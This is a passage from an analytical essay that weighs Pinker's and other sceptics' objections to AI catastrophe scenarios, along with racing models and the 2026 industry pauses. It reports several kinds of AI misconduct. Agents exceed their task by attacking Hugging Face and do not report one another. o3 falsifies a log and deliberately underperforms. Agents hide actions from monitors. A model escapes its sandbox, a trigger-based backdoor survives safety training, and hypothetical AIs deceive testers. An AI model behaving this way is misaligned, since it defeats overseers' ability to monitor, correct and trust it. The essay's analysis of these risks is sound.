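Alexander's case is stronger when he cites past predictions. In 2022 he and Pinker took part in an email debate about whether larger language models would keep improving. According to *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, Pinker's side was more impressed by GPT-3's blunders and Alexander's by its abilities. One blunder was that early models could not say how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and then adds another. Alexander predicted that later versions would manage it, Pinker guessed that they would not, and GPT-4 did it easily. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that models could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that they would improve exponentially. IT之家 reports that he has since admitted underestimating how capable language models would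 become.

Alexander accepts that progress will level off eventually, but he argues that nobody has a good argument for expecting this to happen just below human ability. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) make the same point with the board game Go in *The Problem*, an introduction to the subject from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Within about a year, Go programs went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. The comparison is limited, though, because a machine can't practise overthrowing a society as it can practise Go.

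Present models are also much better at some things than others. Alexander expects this to matter less over time, because if every ability keeps improving, even the weakest will eventually exceed the human level. As an invented example, suppose people score 100 at everything, while a machine scores 300 at mathematics and 40 at practical judgment. If both its scores double every two years, its judgment will pass the human level in under three years. But if its judgment levels off at 90, it will never reach the human level, however good its mathematics becomes. METR found that leading systems still do worse on work that calls for judgment. That is some reason to take the possibility of a plateau seriously, though it doesn't show that judgment has stopped improving.

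Pinker's point about observation and experiment still holds, but it limits only how quickly a machine can learn, and it applies to people too. A superintelligence in Bostrom's sense would have to be far better than the best scientists, which is a much lower standard than knowing everything. Pinker's argument counts against an all-knowing machine, which neither story requires.

### Whether intelligence brings a desire for power

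Pinker's second complaint is that people who tell these stories confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. In *Enlightenment Now* he wrote that being able to work out how to reach a goal is separate from having any particular goal. People have both intelligence and a taste for power because they evolved in competition with one another, but an engineer need not give an intelligent machine a taste for power. In a comment on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, a reader quotes him ridiculing the idea that a tool would develop an "alpha-male lust for domination". He was still raising the matter in late November, when Shermer interviewed him in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up* (2026).

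Readers of the 2022 debate objected that the stories depend on instrumental convergence rather than on a lust for power. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) explains that some intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, are useful for almost any final goal. A machine whose only goal is to win at Go cannot win if someone switches it off. Cohen's agent takes energy from people only because energy helps it guard a camera.

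Pinker's separation of intelligence from goals is very close to a premise of Bostrom's, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Pinker concludes that a clever machine need not want power, and Bostrom that it need not want anything good for people. Both conclusions follow, so the premise cannot settle the dispute. Sceptics often object, as Pinker himself has, that a really clever machine would see that its goal was a mistake, but the premise counts against that objection.

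### Too clever to misread its instructions

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, gives the fullest version of this objection. In the scenario behind the title, people program a computer to maximise human pleasure, and it puts everyone on an intravenous drip. Loosemore asks how a machine could be clever enough to overpower the human race and still believe that kindness means forcing people into something they violently oppose. We would doubt the sanity of a person who proposed such a plan.

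Bill Hibbard had made a similar reply to Yudkowsky in 2006. Yudkowsky had imagined designers teaching a machine to recognise happiness from photographs of smiling people, and the machine then filling the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard said this assumed a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face. Pinker made much the same point in *Enlightenment Now*.

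Loosemore also argues that a capable machine would know that its concepts were vague, its information incomplete and its reasoning sometimes cut short for lack of time. If its programmers told it that the drip plan resulted from a design error, the scenario would work only if the machine answered "I don't care", as though its conclusions could not be wrong. Loosemore calls this assumption the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", and says that no intelligent system could hold it while knowing how fallible it was. He expects that even a badly designed machine would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to weigh many considerations together, as human minds do.

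A machine can be modest about its beliefs without doubting its goal, so the contradiction is only apparent. A tax adviser who knows exactly what a new law was meant to achieve can use that knowledge to find arrangements that its drafters failed to foresee. If a minister tells her that the government meant to tax one of these arrangements, she learns nothing new, and she has made no error of reasoning. Similarly, a machine built to raise a measure of pleasure could agree that its programmers had intended something else and still be right that the drip would raise the measure.

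In the reward story, Cohen's agent covers the camera because it understands better than its designers did where its reward comes from. A less intelligent agent might have kept trying to improve the world. Loosemore's objection therefore applies to stories about a machine that misunderstands kindness, such as the happiness example in the superintelligence story, but not to the reward story.

Loosemore has a better point about consultation. Yudkowsky had considered code that would make the machine check whether its programmers were satisfied, and had worried that it might rewire their brains to make them say yes. Loosemore asks why a machine that must consult its programmers before acting would rewire them before consulting them. A strict rule to get approval first would forbid the rewiring. But Yudkowsky was describing an instruction to maximise the programmers' satisfaction, which would permit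 it. Designers would have to build in the strict rule, and even then the machine might ask permission in a misleading way.

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021) made a related argument about ethics, which Häggström describes and then answers. They say the case for extinction risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that people could not control a superintelligence is about general intelligence, which covers the whole range of human abilities and more. The claim that any intelligence can go with any goal is only about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving whatever goal one has. But they argue that a machine with all human abilities could also reason about ethics, and do it better than we can, so it would surely see that killing everyone to make paperclips was wrong and choose a better goal. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to suppose that a Go-playing superintelligence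 could think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, but never of the value of keeping a promise.

Häggström agrees that the machine could have such thoughts, but asks what it would do with them. If a paperclip maximiser considers whether it ought to preserve ecosystems instead, it still judges both goals by how many paperclips they would produce, so it keeps its current goal for the reason Bostrom gave. It would switch if a more powerful machine threatened to destroy it and offered to maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips in return for its cooperation, but only because accepting would produce more paperclips. The machine may know precisely what people meant and why they object, but that knowledge does not make it want to do what they want.

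This reply depends partly on how Häggström defines a goal. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a supremely intelligent machine could not recognise that ecosystems mattered more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine which switched for that reason would never have been a true paperclip maximiser, because its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. This answer is consistent, but it does not settle which kind of goal a real machine would have. Häggström allows that people may have no final goals, which is partly why they can reconsider how they live. A system trained on human writing might also lack final goals. He also leaves some room for moral realism, the view that certain moral claims are true whatever anyone wants. His argument shows that intelligence does not guarantee a good goal, but an intelligent machine might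 still abandon a bad goal.

There is now some practical evidence on the narrower point about understanding. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had not misread their instructions. They often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and most of them continued.

### Whether competent engineers would prevent it

In *Enlightenment Now* Pinker also objected that the stories require engineers gifted enough to build an all-powerful machine, yet careless enough to give it control of the world without testing it. This is a serious argument, because engineers normally check that something like a bridge is safe before they let people use it. A company that wants an AI to run a power station can let it advise the operators for a year, then run one pump, and extend its authority only if it does well. Early versions with bad goals would probably be clumsy, and their makers would notice the problem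 while it was still small. Customers also don't want dangerous products.

But the engineers' skill is not enough if their employers are in a hurry. IT之家 reports that Pinker did not foresee how recklessly AI companies would release their products, and that many of the people driving this competition come from the group that had long warned about the risks. This is a large concession, because his argument relied as much on the companies' caution as on their engineers' skill. The companies' record since then is mixed. Singal notes in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that OpenAI decided in September not to release its latest model because of safety concerns. But in July, OpenAI did not realise that the agents attacking Hugging Face were its own until a week after Hugging Face had shut out the last of them.

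Tests also become less informative if the machine can recognise them. In the *AI 2027* ending that Pinker quotes, the superintelligence cures most diseases and ends poverty while it waits for its makers to believe they have solved the problem of its goals, and then it kills them. Such a machine would pass every test and every probationary year at the power station. But its predecessors would also have had to avoid giving themselves away when they were less able to hide. The agents of 2026 gave themselves away constantly, so testing can still reveal a good deal, though this helps only if developers act on what they find.

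As a simpler safeguard, Mind Matters suggested that programmers who had given a computer the aim of total control could presumably remove that aim. This is true of an ordinary program. If a heating system runs all night because one line of code sets the house to 25 degrees, someone can find the line and change it. In a trained AI model, each of a vast collection of numbers may contribute slightly to thousands of behaviours. If training has produced an aim such as seizing control or impressing the grader, there is no line of code that programmers can delete to remove it.

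Developers can train the model further by rewarding the better responses to many requests. This post-training turns a program that only continues a document into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses many dangerous requests. It can also correct specific faults. After such training, o3 almost stopped falsifying a log, but it became more likely to underperform deliberately in another test.

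The method changes behaviour in the situations that developers think to include, and they have to hope that the change carries over to others. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, tested whether it does. Training is the only sense in which such models can be programmed, and the researchers deliberately trained theirs to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour persisted through standard safety training, most strongly in the largest models. Provoking the models into bad behaviour and training them against it could even teach them to recognise their real cue more precisely, so that they behaved well at all other times.

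That experiment shows that good behaviour after correction is weak evidence that the unwanted aim has gone. It does not show that ordinary training produces hidden aims, because the researchers put this one there on purpose. Developers can also go back to a copy of the model saved before the fault appeared and train it differently, which is closer to what Mind Matters meant. They can do this only if they find the fault early and can tell which part of the training caused it.

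Training a system on examples may capture human values more completely than writing them down as rules. Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile. If just one were left out, such as our dislike of boredom, the best future by the remaining standards might be a single pleasant moment repeated forever. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replies that human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong. A child drawing from memory may forget the nose, but an image generator trained on photographs almost never does. Similarly, people who tried to list everything they valued would probably forget something important, while a system that learned from enough examples might get close enough. Grace adds that this would fail if training produced a system that understood its situation and only pretended to share our values. The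 argument also assumes that the system would come to care about what people value, which is harder to achieve than teaching it what they value, as the example of the tax adviser shows.

### How single-minded a useful machine has to be

Both stories are most dangerous when the machine pursues its goal without limit, and Grace questions whether anyone would want to build a machine like that. She strictly defines a utility maximiser as a machine that gives every possible outcome a score and always takes the action it expects to score highest. Such a machine has a reason to control anything that could affect the outcome. For example, someone who wants everything to be red and someone who wants everything to be a cube could in principle both be satisfied with red cubes, but they will compete for energy if each project might fail without enough of it.

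No physical machine can be a perfect maximiser, because the calculation is too large. Real systems can only approach the ideal, and Grace uses a thermostat to illustrate how they might do so. A simple one switches the heating on and off. A better one also opens and closes the windows. A far more advanced one improves the insulation, pays for research into heating, and finally builds a mining empire, all to keep one room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. A designer could stop near the beginning of this progression and still have a comfortable room. Grace thinks someone could build a robot that tidied a house reliably using a huge number of simple reactions, such as moving north whenever it was in the hallway. The robot would not tend to look for new ways to make houses tidy.

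Buyers have reasons to want something more ambitious. A more goal-directed system takes over more of the planning, so its owner can name a result and leave the rest to the machine. But if a maximiser does great harm whenever its instructions are slightly wrong, it will harm its owner in smaller ways long before it can threaten the world. Grace compares this with hiring, where many employers would choose someone who follows the rules predictably over someone who advances the company's interests in unforeseen ways. She expects the market to favour systems that do most of what their users want without side effects bad enough to put those users off. Such systems may still be more ambitious than is good for society, since some of the harm would fall on other people.

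Another argument is that a system with inconsistent preferences will tend to make them consistent, and so become a maximiser on its own. Grace accepts that there is some pressure in this direction but doubts that it always works. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples, so that its preferences run in a circle. It notices that it sometimes ranks oranges above pears and sometimes below, so it decides to value them equally. Apples still beat bananas, bananas equal oranges, oranges now equal pears, and pears still beat apples, so the circle remains. Grace thinks such failures are probably less common than successes, but people would have to measure how fast a real system would become consistent.

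When Grace wrote in 2022, the best-known systems produced text or a picture on request and then stopped. She described a possible future in which most demand was for tools like these. Since then AI companies have put much effort into agents that browse, write programs and work unsupervised for hours, and OpenAI trained the research model behind most of the July attack to be persistent. Demand has therefore moved towards the more dangerous end of her scale, though not as far as the mining empire, since those agents did not try to gather unlimited resources. But a customer who wants a month of unsupervised work is paying for a system that finds its own way around obstacles, and some of those obstacles will be rules that other people made for good reasons.

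## Whether rivalry or agreement would keep the machines from being built

Companies already compete to sell agents that can work unsupervised for hours. People might still never build the machines in the doomsday stories, either because they are too divided to do it or because they agree not to.

### The Tower of Babel

Mind Matters compares the all-powerful computer to the biblical tower meant to reach heaven, which its builders abandoned once they no longer spoke the same language. It expects people to abandon the computer too, because they will soon want different things. It thinks hostile groups are more likely to program powerful computers to destroy the ones their enemies are planning.

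This assumes that all of humanity would have to cooperate to build the machine, but both stories require only one successful builder. The United States, with British and Canadian help, built the first atomic bombs in about three years. It did so while at war, and it started partly because it feared that Germany would build one first.

Disagreements among AI developers have so far led to more companies developing AI. A group that left OpenAI founded Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and once its chief scientist, left to found Safe Superintelligence. Elon Musk, another co-founder, started xAI.

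Several organisations now say that superintelligence is their goal. In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company was beginning to aim beyond AGI, at "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". That summer Meta set up Meta Superintelligence Labs and paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of the data company Scale AI, whose founder joined Meta to help run the new labs. Safe Superintelligence had raised about $3 billion by then without selling anything. In September 2025 the head of the Chinese technology company Alibaba named artificial superintelligence as its long-term aim, alongside a plan to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and computing over three years. Microsoft formed a superintelligence team in November.

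Anthropic has since raised more than any of these sums. It took in $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public on 19 November 2026, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). That is very roughly twice what the wartime atomic bomb project cost in today's money. Business Today reports that Jacob Coxon, who had done research for both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September and accused the two companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

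A developer's stated aim of building a superintelligence is weak evidence that it can. The word "superintelligence" attracts investors and staff, and much of the money pays for computers that serve present customers. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and 69.6 per cent said a superintelligence would require a fundamental breakthrough. If they are right, the programmes may fail because the science is difficult, not because of a lack of unity.

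Mind Matters' point about sabotage deserves more attention than its Babel story. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that any state making a bid for AI dominance could expect rivals to sabotage the attempt, at first with covert cyberattacks and if necessary by bombing data centres. They hoped this threat would deter such bids, much as nuclear retaliation deters nuclear attack. Sabotage might well delay a project that depends on a few enormous buildings, but the saboteurs would have to find the right building and act before the developer copied the finished program elsewhere. The Stuxnet cyberattack did not end Iran's nuclear programme. Groups that want to destroy each other's machines also have a reason to build AI that is very good at breaking into computers. OpenAI was testing that ability when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

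### Why more rivals may mean less caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model of a race between n teams to show how rivalry affects safety. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its machine works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

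A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount, ε. This raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, because the winner's machine works with probability s and the team loses e if the success belongs to someone else. The cut also has a cost. The team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the cost balance when

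s = μ / (e × n).

If this exceeds 1, the teams take every precaution. With μ = 2 and e = 1, two teams choose s = 1 and there is no risk. Five teams choose s = 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. Halving the enmity between the five teams raises s to 0.8 and cuts the risk to 20 per cent.

Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know more. With μ = 2 and e = 1, they yield these chances of disaster:

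| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

The danger grows when teams know how strong they and their rivals are, because they can tell when cutting corners would help them win. A team that knows it is weak has little chance unless it takes risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to take risks to stay ahead.

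Extra rivals reduce the danger in one case, when each team knows only its own capability and capability counts for much more than the speed gained by skimping on safety. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3 per cent to about 1.3 per cent. The risk falls because only weak teams take risks, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak.

The model assumes that a careless winner causes a disaster, so it is not evidence that a disaster would happen. It also leaves out regulators, customers and sabotage, and it doesn't let teams quit the race. It does show that disunity alone offers no protection. Mind Matters' world of many hostile groups has a high n and a high e, and the danger in the model is usually greatest under those conditions.

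Later work mostly supports this. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes how a company that spends less on safety to gain speed gives its competitors a reason to do the same, which could continue until winning was barely worth it even for the winner. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model from the same year by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which splitting a fixed amount of resources among more companies shifts spending towards speed.

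The same paper summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh that gives some support to the idea that people would hold back. Two firms decide how fast to advance while facing a disaster that would hit them both. When the risk is low they race forever, but when it is high enough neither will race. But real companies would have to agree that the risk was high. If they disagree, the least worried company decides whether to build. Fudenberg and Koh also find that firms have more trouble keeping to a slow pace if they can hide their capabilities. This complicates the earlier result that knowing a rival's progress may tempt a company to cut corners, because a company that has agreed to slow down needs to know whether its rival is doing so too.

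There is a little evidence about how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players took more unsafe steps when they were behind, and that unsafe play by one encouraged it in the other. But the races were short, and any harm fell on the player who took the risk, whereas a real disaster would also hurt other people. The main findings also came from analyses the researchers had not planned.

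Governments may reason like the players who were behind. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a risk of more than 10 per cent of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. It adds that a race would leave less time for safety research, make the United States and China less able to cooperate on it, and encourage secrecy. But in a survey of people working in national security, reported in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 61 per cent thought the risk of an AI catastrophe was already high enough that they would stop pushing to keep America's lead. The institute closed the survey before the summer's incidents.

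### Whether many machines would check one another

Even if rivals build powerful machines, the machines might restrain each other. A machine trying to seize control would then have to defeat both people and other machines, including some whose owners had set them to stop it. This is more plausible if no developer gets far ahead. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan attack on Dario Amodei's proposals, quotes him as writing in November that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. But if AI begins to speed up its own development, a lead of a few months could matter much more than it does now.

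Cold Takes' *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* grants that machines might keep each other in check but gives two reasons not to rely on this. First, developers use similar training methods, which might give machines from different companies similar aims, such as collecting digital records of human approval. Second, machines with different aims might still cooperate against people, then divide the world by bargaining or fighting. They might find it easier to verify and enforce deals with each other than with people.

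The agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated without anyone telling them to, and none reported the others. But they all came from one company and nearly all ran on the same model, so their behavior is better evidence that copies of a model will not police each other than that models from rival companies would conspire.

Machines that did fight could harm people as a side effect, since attacks on a rival's electricity supply would also cut off hospitals and water pumps. In the reward story, a second machine guarding a second camera would compete with the first for the same energy, and a stalemate between them would leave people no better off. People gain from a balance of power only if some of the machines are on their side, or at least need them.

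Mind Matters offers an alternative to the doomsday stories, in which people who control the software use it against people who don't. It points to China and the harm that many powerful computers could do in the service of a totalitarian state. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, similarly calls centralised control of AI the biggest danger because AI will come to mediate all the information people receive.

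Many researchers share this order of priorities. In the Cybernews survey, 37.9 per cent thought misuse by people was the greatest risk of the next ten years, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Another 28.2 per cent chose effects on society such as concentrated power, and 20.4 per cent machines that pursue aims their designers did not intend. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports a much larger survey, in which more than 4,000 researchers were asked an open question about what worried them most. About 11 per cent named malicious use and 3 per cent named AI out of control. These figures are lower partly because people spread their answers over more topics when a question is open.

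Both kinds of danger could arise together. A government that wanted to watch and control its population would have a reason to build very capable agents and connect them to cameras, records and police. If those agents then pursued aims of their own, they would already have much of the access a hostile machine would need. The scenario of government control also assumes that someone builds powerful machines, so it cannot support the claim that nobody will.

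### Attempts at restraint in 2025 and 2026

If people are too divided to build such a machine together, they will also have trouble agreeing not to build one, though many have tried to reach such an agreement.

| Step | Who it binds | What it asks or promises | Effect on the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, October 2025 | Nobody | A ban until science and the public support going ahead | None directly |
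| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July 2026 | Nobody | US government help in developing ways to slow AI | None directly |
| Amodei's essay and the replies, September 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI, by their own word | Access for outside evaluators, and support for a slower pace | No fixed slowdown |
| OpenAI's pause, September 2026 | OpenAI, by its own decision | No training of its most capable models until it improved security | Stopped, then resumed on 1 October |
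| White House accord, September 2026 | Six companies, voluntarily | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | No halt |
| Anthropic's delay, November 2026 | Anthropic, by its own decision | A start on its next model at least six weeks late | Slowed |

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, published by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make today's systems possible, signed it.

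The July 2026 letter asked for less but came from people closer to the work. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed it, including senior executives. According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), it asked the US government to help develop the tools needed to slow AI down if that ever became necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Some signatories wanted more. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the expected acceleration in AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said people had to coordinate to slow the race in order to survive.

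Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), which quotes Gao, compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma. Each company may prefer that everyone slow down rather than race, but each gains by going faster whatever the others do, so they all race. On this view, the companies need an outsider to hold them all to the same pace, and by September their leaders were asking for that. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that racing forward at all costs seemed absurd once one understood the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

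Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* followed on 12 September. It proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of work across the industry, and cooperating internationally. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the first proposal and that Altman promised to match it. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

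Other powerful people refused. President Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins" and called the fears a hoax, and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most AI chips, said a slowdown would not happen. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, said companies that thought their unreleased models were dangerous should slow down on their own instead of asking the government to intervene. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China called the proposal a "Cold War tactic".

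Sacks had a point, since a company can stop on its own, and OpenAI did so that month. A research model had got some access to the internet through a mistake in how its environment was set up, and the company responded by stopping all training of its strongest models. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. They found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed before it resumed training on 1 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). The halt had lasted less than two weeks. Later that month, METR and Redwood Research said that a review earlier in the year had found a way for OpenAI's agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting its main safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the repairs.

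Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord on 29 September. The Associated Press described it as a promise by the companies to police themselves. The accord has no legal force, and its reported terms cover how companies supervise their work but don't address its pace. That helps explain how Trump and Huang could sign it while opposing a slowdown. The government's screening of new models before release is also voluntary. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that Trump set up a system for it by executive order earlier in the year.

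### The delay at Anthropic

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next main model from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns from a vast collection of data. The company had decided that the next model needed better security and alignment than it could yet provide. UA.News reports that no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security, began moving more than 100 others, and fixed over 18,000 weaknesses in its systems. Smaller research projects continued, which would make up for some of the lost time. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January.

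Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. It barred each new model that advances the frontier from helping to develop later ones for 14 days after training, except in safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend. He compares the wait to the control rods in a nuclear reactor, because it would keep AI from speeding up its own development before people have had time to study each new model.

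Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied within hours with their own proposal. *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, a Chinese version of the UA.News article, describes a limit on how much more intelligent than people a superintelligence may be, which could rise as safety methods improved, and a requirement that companies show they have reliable protection against the risks of each level before moving up to it. The first test would be whether people could see and understand what the model was doing. OpenAI suggested measuring intelligence by how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text, but Pachocki admitted that companies calculate this differently, so outsiders could not easily compare their results. The proposal gave the government no defined role and set no penalties. OpenAI said it would give up superintelligence altogether if building it meant losing human control.

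These were real sacrifices, though perhaps smaller than they seemed. A company three months ahead of its nearest rival loses about half its lead if it delays by six weeks. But each new model costs more than the last, and the journalist Reed Albergotti argues that slowing down suits the companies because investors can then see how they might make a profit. Anthropic's shares rose 16 per cent on the day of the announcement. Sacks had accused the company in 2025 of frightening people to win regulation that would protect it from competitors. The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam complained that Amodei writes pages about controlling AI but doesn't discuss how to control the officials who would hold the off switch.

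Not all competitors waited. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and a Google manager had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of AI improving itself.

This record weakens the view that people simply would not build such a machine. The companies held back over security, misuse and the conditions for starting the next model, but they kept the larger goal. OpenAI's proposed limit would permit a superintelligence that was not too far above people. Restraint would break the second link in the chain only if it covered every capable developer for as long as anyone could build the machine, and the restraint of 2026 covered one company at a time and lasted weeks. The record also weakens the opposite view, that competition makes any pause impossible, because two of the leading companies accepted delays in a close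 race and used the time to find and repair faults.

### Whether a slowdown could become law

Many researchers would welcome more restraint. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of those surveyed favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced models. That matches the Cybernews results, in which 39.2 per cent wanted to slow down, 15.7 per cent wanted a temporary pause and 25.5 per cent wanted to keep the present pace. The Cybernews survey had 103 respondents, 44 per cent in Europe and 21 per cent in North America, so it is a poor guide to the whole profession, and it did not commit anyone to slowing down. A survey covered by Tech Brew (2025) found less agreement, though it asked a different question. Four in ten researchers said AI should not develop as quickly as possible, and 29 per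 cent said it should.

The public also leans towards caution. In October, 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). A poll for Politico in six Western countries found that about half of adults favoured halting further development to reduce the risks, with support ranging from 45 per cent in Germany to 51 per cent in Britain. *Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie* (Dima, 2026) adds that many respondents would accept their own country falling behind if this made AI safer. The economist Alex Tabarrok argues that businesses lose influence over an issue as voters come to care about it, which would make it harder for AI companies to write the rules for their own benefit.

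A law would also remove a legal obstacle, because competitors who agree among themselves to slow down may be breaking cartel rules. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. But when the Council on Foreign Relations surveyed 350 foreign policy experts about the period to 2035, only 5 per cent expected national institutions to keep pace with AI, and more than 80 per cent expected its governance to be fragmented.

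An American law would not bind Chinese companies. If Amodei is right that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead, a three-month stop by all of them would leave a lead of three to nine months at most, even if the Chinese companies did not speed up. A smaller lead could disappear. A permanent ban would need China's agreement and a way to check that both sides complied. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) quotes one expert who thinks such an agreement could be harder to negotiate than the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War. Inspectors can count missiles, but a data centre that answers customers' questions one week can train a new model the next.

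## How the published probabilities are calculated

In 2022 Cohen estimated a 20 per cent chance that laws all over the world would stop anyone from building the machine in the reward story. He adds this to four other figures in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* to get the chance that people survive. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or some equally permanent disaster. Cohen wrote the essay for a prize offered by the Future Fund, a charitable fund, and it remains the most detailed attempt to estimate probabilities for the reward story.

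### Cohen's five ways to survive

All of Cohen's figures assume that someone deploys AGI by 2070. He sets no deadline for what happens afterwards, so the catastrophe could come much later. A "dangerously advanced" AI is again one that could take over the world.

| Way to survive | Cohen's figure |
|---|---|
| Every country where developers might work bans the dangerous designs and enforces the ban | 20% |
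| One group, or a few, stops everyone else using weapons, spyware or less advanced AI | 15% |
| One group, or a few, stops everyone else using a dangerously advanced AI that it has managed to make safe | 13% |
| Hardly anyone is careless, or no machine ever becomes dangerously advanced | 3% |
| At least one of the paper's six assumptions fails in every machine that careless developers run | 10% |
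| Total | 61% |

That leaves 39 per cent for catastrophe.

Cohen estimates the first figure almost country by country. He gives the European Union a 90 per cent chance of passing a suitable law, China 75 per cent, the United States 60 per cent and Saudi Arabia 50 per cent. He also gives a 50 per cent chance that the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber will retire in time or find nowhere he wants to live that allows such work. The chance of all thirteen estimated outcomes happening would be about 0.1 per cent if they were independent, but could be as high as 50 per cent, the lowest single estimate, if they all depended on the same thing. Cohen settles on 30 per cent, which requires countries to follow one another closely, and then reduces it to 20 per cent because governments might fail to enforce the laws.

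The next two figures are also generous. Cohen gives a 35 per cent chance that some group will try to watch or attack everyone who could build such a machine, without the permission of all the governments concerned, and a 28 per cent chance that a group will both try and succeed, which implies that four in five attempts would work. He asks which existing organisation would even want to threaten every well-funded programmer in the world, including those at the US defence department.

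The 10 per cent in the last row is the chance that people are safe by this route because every machine breaks at least one of the paper's six assumptions, not the chance that the paper's argument is wrong. Cohen thinks the assumptions could easily fail for some machines. For example, he gives a 40 per cent chance that at least 40 per cent of careless developers' machines won't seek information in the way the argument requires. But one machine that meets all six assumptions is enough for a catastrophe.

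Cohen says he made all these figures optimistic and warns readers not to take them for his real beliefs. He chose numbers he was willing to defend against someone more hopeful, and he presents 39 per cent as a minimum.

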